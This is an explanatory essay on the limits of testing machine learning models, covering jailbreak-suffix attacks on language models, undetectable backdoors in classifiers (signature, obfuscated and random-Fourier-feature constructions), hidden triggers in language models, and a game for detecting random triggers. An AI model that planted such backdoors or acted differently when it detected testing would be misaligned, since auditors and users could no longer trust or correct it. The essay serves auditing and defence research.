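# Distributional and adversarial guarantees for machine learning models, and when they require looking inside the model

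## Two kinds of guarantee and two kinds of access

A machine learning model is a function controlled by a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the function does well on example data. Nobody writes down the rule that the model ends up applying, and nobody can read it off the weights of a large neural network the way a programmer reads source code. Anyone who wants to rely on the model, such as a bank, a regulator or its developer, therefore needs some other reason to believe that it will not fail. A failure is any outcome the user wants to avoid, such as a wrong label on an X-ray or a set of instructions for making a weapon. The logical form of the assurance matters more here than the type of failure, and people often confuse its two forms.

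A distributional guarantee is a bound on how often a model fails on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Write M for the model and D for the distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible input. The guarantee is then:

Pr [M fails on x] ≤ p, for x drawn from D

This is the usual target of testing. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), for instance, a safety test is meant to show, from randomly chosen test cases, that the actual failure probability is no higher than a required value. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the same quantity when it is too small for random sampling to measure.

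An adversarial guarantee is a claim that a model does not fail on any input in a stated set S, even if an opponent picks the input:

M does not fail on x, for every x in S

The claim is meaningless unless the set S is stated. S could be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel, or all prompts that consist of a given request plus twenty further tokens (the word fragments that language models read). *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of question as worst-case robustness, which concerns whether any adversarial example exists within a stated neighbourhood of a natural input. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. With language models, the alteration is often a string of near-gibberish added to the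 end of a harmful request to make the model comply.

An adversarial guarantee covers "all x", while a distributional guarantee covers "almost all x". One bad input in S makes an adversarial guarantee false, however unlikely that input is. A distributional guarantee can hold despite millions of bad inputs if D gives them little total probability. The adversarial guarantee doesn't always imply the distributional one, because a model can be perfect on S and fail badly outside it, where D may put most of its weight. A distributional guarantee does rule out every failure in S if D gives each input in S a probability of at least q and the failure rate is proven to be below q. For realistic inputs q is extremely small, so this is rarely useful.

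Language models complicate both definitions slightly because their output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues criticize current safety evaluations for focusing on which inputs produce harm and ignoring this randomness. A distributional guarantee can account for it by treating the random draw as part of x. An adversarial guarantee needs a convention, e.g. that M fails on x if the probability of a bad answer to x exceeds some threshold.

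Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observed that machine learning researchers had mostly measured expected performance, assuming that a model would meet the same distribution in use as in training. Security engineers cannot assume that, since an attacker will choose whichever strategy works best. Papernot concluded that security needs to move from testing to verification.

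### Robust accuracy, the common mixture

Many published robustness figures are neither of these guarantees. Robust accuracy is the share of natural inputs on which the model stays correct under every permitted alteration:

Pr [M is correct on every x′ in N(x)], for x drawn from D

where N(x) is the neighbourhood of x, i.e. the set of its permitted alterations. There is an average on the outside and a worst case on the inside. It is easy to misread. A robust accuracy of 90% does not mean that an attacker succeeds one time in ten. It means that for one natural input in ten a successful alteration exists, and an attacker who is free to choose the starting input as well will start from that tenth and succeed every time.

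Usually nobody can check every x′, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. That gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of those inputs. Chen and colleagues ran such an attack on three small open language models with 50 harmful requests. With no defence, or with any of four deterministic defences, the models refused between 0% and 2% of the requests. Under three defences that randomly alter the prompt before the model processes it, they refused 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues do not trust the higher numbers. They argue that a twenty-token suffix is long enough to change what a request means, so true robustness ought to be low, and that the randomness mainly hinders the search for a successful suffix. A lower limit on robust accuracy requires a certificate, a checkable proof that the model has the stated property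 on every input in the set.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate were p, a record this clean would come up with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability has sunk to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

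because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has the exact counts: 29 clean trials put the rate below 0.10, 299 put it below 0.01 and 2,995 put it below 0.001.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
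|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.0057 | 5.7 million | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.0014 | 1.4 million | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 300,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 30,000 | below 0.01% |
| 3 billion | 0.000000001 | 1 | effectively nil |

The top row is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts, and the last column follows Kaur's calculation. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 95% chance of passing AdvBench with no failures. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless, and they can rule out more common failures. For example, 299 clean tests are enough to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100 uses. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests, and even that rate may not be low enough. Angell and colleagues point out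 that people query language models billions of times a day, so a one-in-a-billion failure would happen daily.

The 3/n figure also assumes independent draws, and test prompts tend to come in families of paraphrases built on one template. Kaur applies the standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 between the answers within a family, the tester should divide the count by 3.4. Ten thousand prompts then do the work of about 2,900, and the bound rises from 0.0003 to about 0.001. (Kaur treats this as a first approximation.)

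The calculation also fails if a tester watches the results come in and stops when they look good, because n must be fixed in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem with a bound that holds simultaneously at every point in testing, so the tester can look as often as she likes. They bound a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next session shows a kind of failure not yet seen. They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to put the probability of a new kind of failure below 10%, which is useful for a developer to know but still very far from one in a billion.

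### When the inputs change

Everything so far concerns inputs from D. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use, and some shift is nearly always present. How much of a distributional guarantee still holds under shift depends on one number.

Let D be the test distribution and D′ the distribution in use, and suppose that no input is more than B times likelier under D′ than under D. The failure rate in use is the sum of D′(x) over all the inputs x on which the model fails. Each term in that sum is at most B × D(x). So the whole sum is at most B times the failure rate under D:

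failure rate under D′ ≤ B × failure rate under D

With ten thousand tests without a failure and B = 10, the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.003, which could be acceptable in many applications. Li and colleagues rely on the same condition when they extend their method to testing on a different distribution. They weight each new failure by the ratio of its input's probability in deployment to its probability in testing, and they require that this ratio be known and never exceed a constant B. A tester who controls the sampling can keep the ratio from exceeding B by drawing a fraction 1/B of the tests from the deployment distribution, but she must know what that distribution is.

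Without some such link between D and D′, the tests put no bound on failures in deployment. Kaur shows that the failures may all lie in a region that the test distribution almost never reaches and the deployment distribution almost always does. Her measurements suggest that the two distributions do differ in practice. She compared two standard collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. As she cautions, one should not read too much into this, because the queries came from ordinary use and attack prompts are supposed to look different from ordinary use. The test prompts may resemble real attack traffic quite well, but no large public collection of such traffic exists to check them against.

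An adversary is the extreme case of distribution shift. Someone who knows one failing input x\* can submit it every time. D′ then puts all its probability on x\*, and B becomes 1/D(x\*). If D is uniform over strings of 100 bits, B is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even if the model passes ten thousand tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is then roughly 4 × 10²⁶, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

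Weaker adversaries do have a usable B. If an adversary can only draw k inputs from D and submit the worst of them, any given input becomes at most k times likelier, so the attack succeeds with probability at most k × p. A distributional guarantee therefore weakens gradually as k grows in a blind search, but it fails immediately against an attacker with a better way of finding the failures, such as a leaked secret.

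A red team is a group of people who try to make a model misbehave before release. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats the red team as a random process that generates inputs from its own distribution, perhaps with a tiny probability of producing one that causes a catastrophe. The danger is that after release, users may explore inputs the red team never considered, or search with more resources than the red team had. Both fit the B-fold bound as shifts away from the red team's distribution, but nobody knows the value of B.

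A determined search that finds nothing can still be much stronger evidence than a large number of random tests. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as probable if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If unsafe models produced harm on a fixed list of prompts at a rate of 0.001 and acceptable models at 0.0005, it would take about 4,400 prompts without harm to provide equally strong evidence. But the 90% figure has to be established by running the campaign on a model known to have the fault, and Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish it. The figure would also be misleadingly high for a model that can tell it is being tested.

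### One failing input in 2¹⁰⁰

The gap between the two guarantees is widest when failures are isolated. Take a model whose input is 100 bits long, about as much information as thirteen characters of plain text. Suppose it fails on exactly one input, and that its outputs everywhere else contain no hint of which one. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible inputs. A million different queries cover 10⁶ of them, so they include the bad one with probability

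10⁶ / (1.27 × 10³⁰) ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁵

or about 10⁻²⁴. Cleverness does not help, because until the tester hits the bad input every answer is exactly what a faultless model would have given, and she has nothing to steer by. Patience does not help much either. A billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have covered about one input in 3,000.

This model satisfies a strong distributional guarantee, with a failure rate of about 10⁻³⁰ under the uniform distribution, but it does not satisfy the adversarial guarantee over all 100-bit inputs.

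Most failures of real models are less isolated than this. Chen and colleagues could find their suffixes because a slightly better suffix makes the harmful answer slightly more probable, so a search can follow these small improvements. Somebody who wants to hide a failure will try to remove them. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data. Owners sometimes plant backdoors in their own models too. Papernot describes watermarking, where the owner trains the model to give a certain response to a chosen trigger and can later recognise a stolen copy by querying it.

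A trigger need not be a single string or stay rare. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary traffic from 2025 would contain almost no inputs that set off this trigger, but by 2032 nearly all inputs would set it off. The failure rate would then jump from about zero to about one, even with no opponent choosing inputs, because B is enormous.

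### What a tester can see

The query argument holds for a tester with black-box access, who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access means being able to read the model's weights, its activations (the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also counts the ability to train the model further as part of white-box access. It describes two other kinds as well: grey-box access, where the tester gets some internal information such as the probabilities of possible next words, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

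White-box access does not always solve the 100-bit problem. If the backdoor is a line of code that compares the input with a stored string, anyone who reads the code can find it in minutes. But a network's weights have no comments explaining what they do, and cryptographers have shown how to build backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect, even with access to all the weights.

The advantage of looking inside the model is also less clear-cut for ordinary attacks. Papernot noted that an attacker with only black-box access can query a model, train a substitute on its answers, find adversarial examples for the substitute and use them on the original. This often works because different models share many of their errors. The experiments of Chen and colleagues count as white-box, but in a matched comparison on one defended model, their attack succeeded on 88% of requests without gradients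 and 43% with them. The attack did need knowledge of how the parts of the system fitted together. When the attackers optimised against the model alone and ignored the filter in front of it, success fell to 8%.

Opinions on the value of inspection differ accordingly. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests don't reliably find adversarial inputs or backdoors, and that close scrutiny requires extensive access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there will always be better methods than direct access to source code, including input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Hilton expects white-box methods to do better than black-box ones on failures too rare to find by sampling, though white-box estimators for such failures are still new.

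Neither side can be right about all guarantees, because what inspection adds depends on the kind of guarantee. For a distributional guarantee, n random tests with no failures are enough to bound the failure rate at about 3/n, so access to the weights can help only in establishing a lower rate or in covering a distribution shift that nobody has sampled. For an adversarial guarantee over a large set of inputs, queries alone can fail completely, as they do with the single bad input, but reading the weights may not succeed either.

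## A loan classifier with an undetectable backdoor

A bank wants a model that approves or rejects loan applications, but it lacks the expertise and the computers to train one, so it hires an outside company. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works through this case and calls the company Snoogle. Snoogle takes the bank's data and returns a classifier that decides based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on past applications it had held back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised.

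The accuracy figure is correct, but Snoogle has kept a key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing details that nobody looks at, such as the last few digits of the requested amount. It can sell this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank has a sound distributional guarantee for applications like its past ones. It would also want an adversarial guarantee that no tiny change to an application reverses the decision, but that is false for every application. The 100-bit model described earlier had only one bad input, while this classifier has one right next to every good input, and random testing still won't find any of them.

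### What "undetectable" means

Let Train be an honest training algorithm. It takes samples from the distribution D and returns a classifier M whose output is +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms:

Backdoor: samples from D → (M̃, bk)

Activate: (x, bk) → x′

Snoogle runs Backdoor in place of Train and gets a classifier M̃ and a backdoor key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns an altered input x′. The altered input must be within a fixed distance γ of x and must receive the opposite decision, so M̃(x′) = −M̃(x).

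So far nothing requires secrecy. For that, M̃ must be computationally indistinguishable from M. Take any auditing algorithm A that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier clean. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A,

|Pr [A(M) = 1] − Pr [A(M̃) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

where the probabilities cover the random choices in training and in the audit. The security parameter λ is roughly the length of the secret. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and ε(λ) must be negligible, i.e. it must eventually fall below 1/λ, 1/λ² and every other such power. If a coin toss decides which kind of classifier the auditor receives, she will do essentially no better than guessing.

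A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it defeats every efficient auditor A with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it defeats every efficient auditor A with white-box access.

In both versions, the backdoored model M̃ has to be as accurate as the clean model M. If it were noticeably less accurate, an auditor could tell the two apart by measuring their accuracy on samples from D. Triggered inputs must therefore make up a vanishing share of D. The bank can't expose a backdoor that meets the definition with a held-out test of any size it can feasibly run.

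### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version that uses no cryptography. Snoogle divides the input, a long list of numbers, into, say, 2,048 groups and picks a secret string v of 2,048 random bits, one per group. The classifier counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether the count is odd or even. If the pattern of odd and even matches v in every group, the classifier outputs the sign of one designated number instead of its normal answer.

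An input that the bank picks without knowing v passes this checksum with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, which is less than 10⁻⁶¹⁶. Snoogle can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, and can choose the decision by also flipping the sign of the designated number if needed. This takes at most 2,049 flips, and the input must contain many more numbers than that. The flips don't change the magnitude of any number.

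This version has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can find v in it, and an applicant who collects enough cleaned profiles can work out v from them and compete with Snoogle.

A digital signature scheme solves the second problem. Such a scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check it, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the signing key. Snoogle treats each input as three parts (w, y, σ), where w is the substance of the application, y is a single bit that encodes a decision, and σ is a block of low-order bits long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored classifier is

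M̃(w, y, σ) = the decision encoded by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

M̃(w, y, σ) = M(w, y, σ), otherwise

The backdoor key is the signing key. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle sets y to the decision it wants, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are λ bits long, this changes at most λ + 1 bits. The method works on any classifier, and Snoogle doesn't need the training data. The only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

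M̃ and M differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do, so she cannot tell the two models apart by querying them. Reading the code does not help her find such an input either, because the code contains only the verification key.

Seeing triggered inputs does not help an outsider make more of them. Every triggered input is a message together with its signature, and the standard security definition for signatures requires that a forger be unable to sign a new message even after requesting signatures on as many others as she likes. An applicant who has bought a hundred cleaned profiles therefore still can't clean another one herself. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Because a classifier may also have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find, their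 definition requires only that seeing triggered inputs give an outsider no advantage in finding further adversarial examples of any kind.

### What a reader of the code would notice

An inspector with access to the weights would see, next to the ordinary classifier, a circuit that verifies signatures and a switch that lets this circuit override the classifier's answer. A loan model has no use for either, so she would know enough to reject the model or remove the circuit, even though she could not exhibit a single application that the model gets wrong. She needs white-box access to find the backdoor, because no feasible number of queries would reveal it.

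Snoogle can try to make the circuit less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a verifier based on lattice problems as a network only four layers deep, so it adds little to a large model. They think it looks more like a naturally trained network than a general-purpose verifier would, but they cannot prove that it is undetectable.

A natural way to try to hide the signature backdoor is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behaviour. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the form that cryptographers know how to build in theory, has a narrower guarantee. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. M and M̃ give different outputs on some inputs, so the guarantee does not cover them, and Goldwasser and colleagues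 noted in 2022 that it was not strong enough to hide the backdoor.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by adding a second condition for opening the backdoor. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Snoogle picks a secret seed of λ bits, stretches it into a string r of 2λ bits and stores r in the circuit. The backdoor now opens only if the low-order bits of the input contain both a valid signature and a seed that stretches to r.

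To see why this hides the backdoor, suppose that Snoogle had stored a truly random string instead of r. No efficient inspector could notice the swap. But there are only 2^λ seeds and 2^(2λ) strings, so the chance that any seed stretches to the random string is at most 2^(−λ), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for λ = 128. Almost certainly, then, the lock can never open, and the circuit gives the same output as the clean classifier on every input. The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation now applies, so the obfuscated versions of this circuit and the clean classifier are indistinguishable. Since the circuit with r is also indistinguishable from the one with the random string, no efficient inspector can tell the obfuscated backdoored classifier from the obfuscated clean one.

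The result covers any training method, provided that the trainer converts the finished network to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates it and converts it back to a network. Honest trainers have to do this too, or the obfuscation itself would give Snoogle away. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have reasons to obfuscate, since it would protect their trade secrets and training data. A bank could still refuse any model it cannot read, which seems to me the obvious policy for a buyer who doesn't trust the seller.

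The attack extends to language models if the key holder can hide a string of bits in an ordinary prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest encoding the bits as typos, where a correct spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that indistinguishability obfuscation remains impractical.

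### Hiding the key in the random numbers

The other main construction of Goldwasser and colleagues needs no obfuscation and adds no machinery to the model. It targets a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

M(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers from the standard bell curve, where d is the length of the input x, and gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The algorithm draws the gᵢ and bᵢ once, then trains only the output weights wᵢ.

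Snoogle runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's data and tampers only with the random draws. It first picks a secret list of numbers bk. Then it draws each gᵢ from a special distribution under which gᵢ·bk always lies extremely close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. To trigger the backdoor, it adds bk to the input. The term inside the cosine grows by 2π times a half-integer, which is an odd multiple of π, and shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign:

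cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + bk) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1, the feature is cos 36° ≈ 0.81. If gᵢ·bk = 3.5, adding bk to x raises the sum to 3.6, and the feature becomes cos 1296° ≈ −0.81. Every feature changes sign in this way, so the weighted sum and the decision do too, whatever output weights the training found. An inspector would find no test for a trigger in the forward pass.

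Goldwasser and colleagues call the special distribution "sparse Gaussian pancakes". Along the secret direction, the gᵢ fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, while in directions at right angles to it they look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. An inspector who knew the secret direction would see the layers at once, but otherwise she has to search a d-dimensional space, and standard statistical methods that look for directions of unusual spread don't help her find it.

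The proof that she cannot succeed is a reduction. If an efficient inspector could tell backdoored networks from clean ones, then anyone with a set of random vectors of unknown origin could run the training algorithm on them, show the inspector the result and learn whether the vectors were pancakes or plain bell-curve draws. But that problem is believed to be hard. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that a close relative of it, called continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding approximately the shortest steps between its points. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm solves these problems, even on a quantum computer, and already rely on that assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

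The guarantee holds even if the inspector sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers that Snoogle used. The construction is weaker than the signature backdoor in one respect, because its trigger is the same for every input. An applicant who sees one application before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other and obtain bk.

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This backdoor relies on a different hardness assumption and can only turn rejections into approvals, though that would probably be enough for a dishonest loan broker.

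| Backdoor | Training method | Do queries expose it? | Do the weights expose it? | Can a buyer make new triggers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Any | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signature | Any | No | Yes, if nothing hides the verifier | No |
| Signature with second lock, obfuscated | Any, followed by obfuscation | No | No | No |
| Random Fourier features | Random Fourier features only | No | No | Yes |

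### Building it in Python

For four years the random-feature backdoor existed mainly as a proof. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard Python numerical libraries and no cryptographic software. Their main test model had 64 inputs, 1,200 random features and a key that affected ten of the inputs. Its accuracy on clean data was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data.

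At first the key flipped only about 83% to 87% of decisions, depending on the run. The software had set a loose tolerance that let each gᵢ·bk lie up to about 0.1 from a half-integer, and small errors across 1,200 features can add up to more than the classifier's margin. When Collins and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8% of decisions. A random fake key of the same kind flipped about half, no better than chance.

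They then ran six statistical tests. Three checked whether the random weights departed from a normal distribution, and three compared the outputs of backdoored and clean models. No test found a significant difference, even when they varied the number of inputs and the share of inputs that the key touched.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works and needs no special tools, but much weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. None of the six tests checks for layers along an unknown direction, the one feature that distinguishes the backdoored weights. Collins and colleagues also compared pairs of clean models to check that their tests had enough power, and again found no differences. This shows that the tests rarely raise false alarms. Showing that they can catch a backdoor would require running them on a cruder one that they should detect.

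The models are also tiny. Such hardness assumptions concern what happens as the dimensions grow, and Collins and colleagues say that their sizes, at most 128 input dimensions, may have no cryptographic strength. The change to the input is also not obviously small at this scale, since the key has length 2√10 ≈ 6.3, while an input of 64 numbers of about unit size has length 8. In the theorem, the key becomes short relative to the input only as the number of input dimensions grows.

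Collins and colleagues point out another way to catch Snoogle without inspecting the model. The backdoor adds the same bk every time, so a bank that keeps its input logs might notice the same offset in unrelated applications. The researchers did not test this.

### What this does to robustness certificates

Suppose that a training algorithm produces perfectly robust classifiers, with no adversarial example within distance γ of any input, and that it has a white-box undetectable backdoor. Then some classifiers have an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from the robust ones.

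An efficient certifier that reads the weights and decides whether to declare a classifier robust must approve backdoored classifiers at almost exactly the same rate as honest ones, and each time it approves a backdoored one it is wrong. A certifier that never makes this mistake must therefore reject nearly all the honest classifiers too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, and they stress that it applies to any future robust training algorithm.

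This conclusion depends on the second supposition, however. By the same argument, if an efficient procedure can prove from the weights that a training algorithm's classifiers are robust up to γ, then no white-box undetectable backdoor of that size exists for that algorithm, so the theorem does not rule out certificates. For an auditor with only black-box access, the supposition always holds, because the signature backdoor works with every training algorithm. Such an auditor cannot establish with any feasible number of queries that an untrusted model, used as delivered, is robust.

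The random-feature backdoor works even if Snoogle trains the output weights with a method that certifies the robustness of linear classifiers. Such a certificate covers only small changes to the features, which are the linear layer's input. Adding bk changes the original input only slightly but reverses every feature, so the certificate does not cover it.

If the original classifier had no adversarial examples, the version with the signature backdoor has one at every input, but nobody can find any of them without the signing key. In practice, the bank's model is then robust against everyone except Snoogle and its customers.

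### How far the result reaches

These results assume a malicious trainer. The theorems give no reason to think that honest training produces such backdoors by accident, and an outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data has much less control than Snoogle. Snoogle also designs the trigger. In separate theoretical work, researchers study when a defender can win if the trigger is random. The input also needs room for a signature, which would fit more easily in a scanned document or a long transaction history than in the few spare digits of a five-field loan form.

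The white-box result without obfuscation is even narrower, since *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* observes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The definition uses that distribution as its standard for a clean model, and a large pre-trained model has no such standard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the 2022 backdoors are undetectable only to inspectors with limited computing power. It studies deeper networks and a stronger notion of undetectability that holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing power.

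Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive if the bank trains the model a little further on its own data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's errors. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every example, and would still do so if one of its weights changed slightly. The gradient for the verifier's weights is therefore zero, and training doesn't change them.

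Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that Snoogle can make any network immune to gradient descent. It combines three copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight in a copy can alter at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same. Every gradient is therefore zero, and further training changes nothing. A bank would have good reason to be suspicious if its weights stayed frozen during training. Whether the random-feature backdoors can be made to survive further training was an open question in 2022, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

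A more promising reply is to verify the training. Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran a specified algorithm on specified data, and checking the proof is much faster than repeating the training. Such a proof would rule out the signature backdoor, because the specified algorithm does not include a signature verifier. By itself, it would not rule out the random-feature backdoor, because Snoogle runs the specified algorithm on the specified data in that case. Publishing the random numbers afterwards would not help either, because they look random.

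The bank has to control where the random numbers come from. It can supply them itself or generate them jointly with Snoogle, using a protocol that neither side can rig. Either way, Snoogle has nothing left to tamper with, so the random-feature backdoor is impossible. The bank relies on checking how the model was made and does not need to examine the weights for signs of tampering.

To prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, Snoogle must do considerably more work than training alone requires. The bank must also be able to specify exactly which algorithm it wants, which is realistic if it is only renting computers. If it hired Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle chooses the algorithm, so there is no agreed procedure to check its work against. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. They also propose a defence that does not require detecting the backdoor, in which the bank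 averages the model's answers over noisy copies of each application.

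## When an inspector can catch a random trigger

Snoogle's backdoors defeat an inspector who must judge the whole classifier before anyone uses it. The bank could instead have her look at each application as it comes in, together with the classifier, and say only whether that application sets off a backdoor. This job is easier because any trigger is now in front of her, and the bank can pass anything she flags to a human. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this job into a game between an attacker and a defender, and asked which kinds of model allow the defender to win.

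### The rules

Both players know a class F of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Every model in F takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. The defender commits to a method of detection, which the attacker knows. Then they play:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original model M from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored model M̃ from F. It must give the opposite output on the trigger, so M̃(x\*) ≠ M(x\*), and it may differ from M on at most a share ε of inputs, so Pr [M̃(x) ≠ M(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D.
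4. The referee tosses a coin and hands the defender either M with a fresh random input from D, or M̃ with x\*.

The defender has white-box access to the model she receives, knows ε, and can ask for random inputs from D labelled with that model's outputs. She wins if she accepts the original model, if she rejects the backdoored one, or if M̃ breaks the rules in step 3. She can win half the time by guessing. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method lets her win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

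In the loan case, Snoogle would first choose an honest classifier. A randomly chosen applicant then offers a bribe, and Snoogle rewrites the classifier to reverse his decision while changing almost nobody else's. Snoogle may make any such change that keeps the classifier in F. The signature backdoor falls outside this game because a random application almost never contains a valid signature.

The referee draws the trigger because the defender would otherwise have no chance. Let F be the class of models that output 1 on exactly one 100-bit string and 0 on all others. Suppose the attacker could see x\* before choosing M. It could then remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by picking the M whose special string is x\* and an M̃ whose special string is some other random string. The two models differ on only two inputs. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender sees a model with a random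 special string and an unrelated random input, so she can't do better than chance even with unlimited computing power.

Under the actual rules, M is already fixed when the referee draws x\*, so M(x\*) is almost certainly 0. The only way to change the output to 1 is to choose the M̃ whose special string is x\*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1, and she will almost always be right.

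The game therefore mixes the two kinds of guarantee, because an opponent picks the model and the distribution but the input is drawn at random. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which compares watermarks, attacks and defences, uses a game in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker picks the inputs. It calls the two definitions incomparable, since each is harder for the defender in one respect.

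### Defence by relearning

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class F. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs that models in F can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "approve if income is at least t" has d = 1. One applicant can get either answer, depending on t, but no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

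Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best winning probability lies in this range, as long as the bounds are above one half:

1 − 15dε ≤ best winning probability ≤ 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

The threshold is ε ≈ 1/d. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor may change one input in a thousand, a good attacker can limit the defender to winning about 50% of the time.

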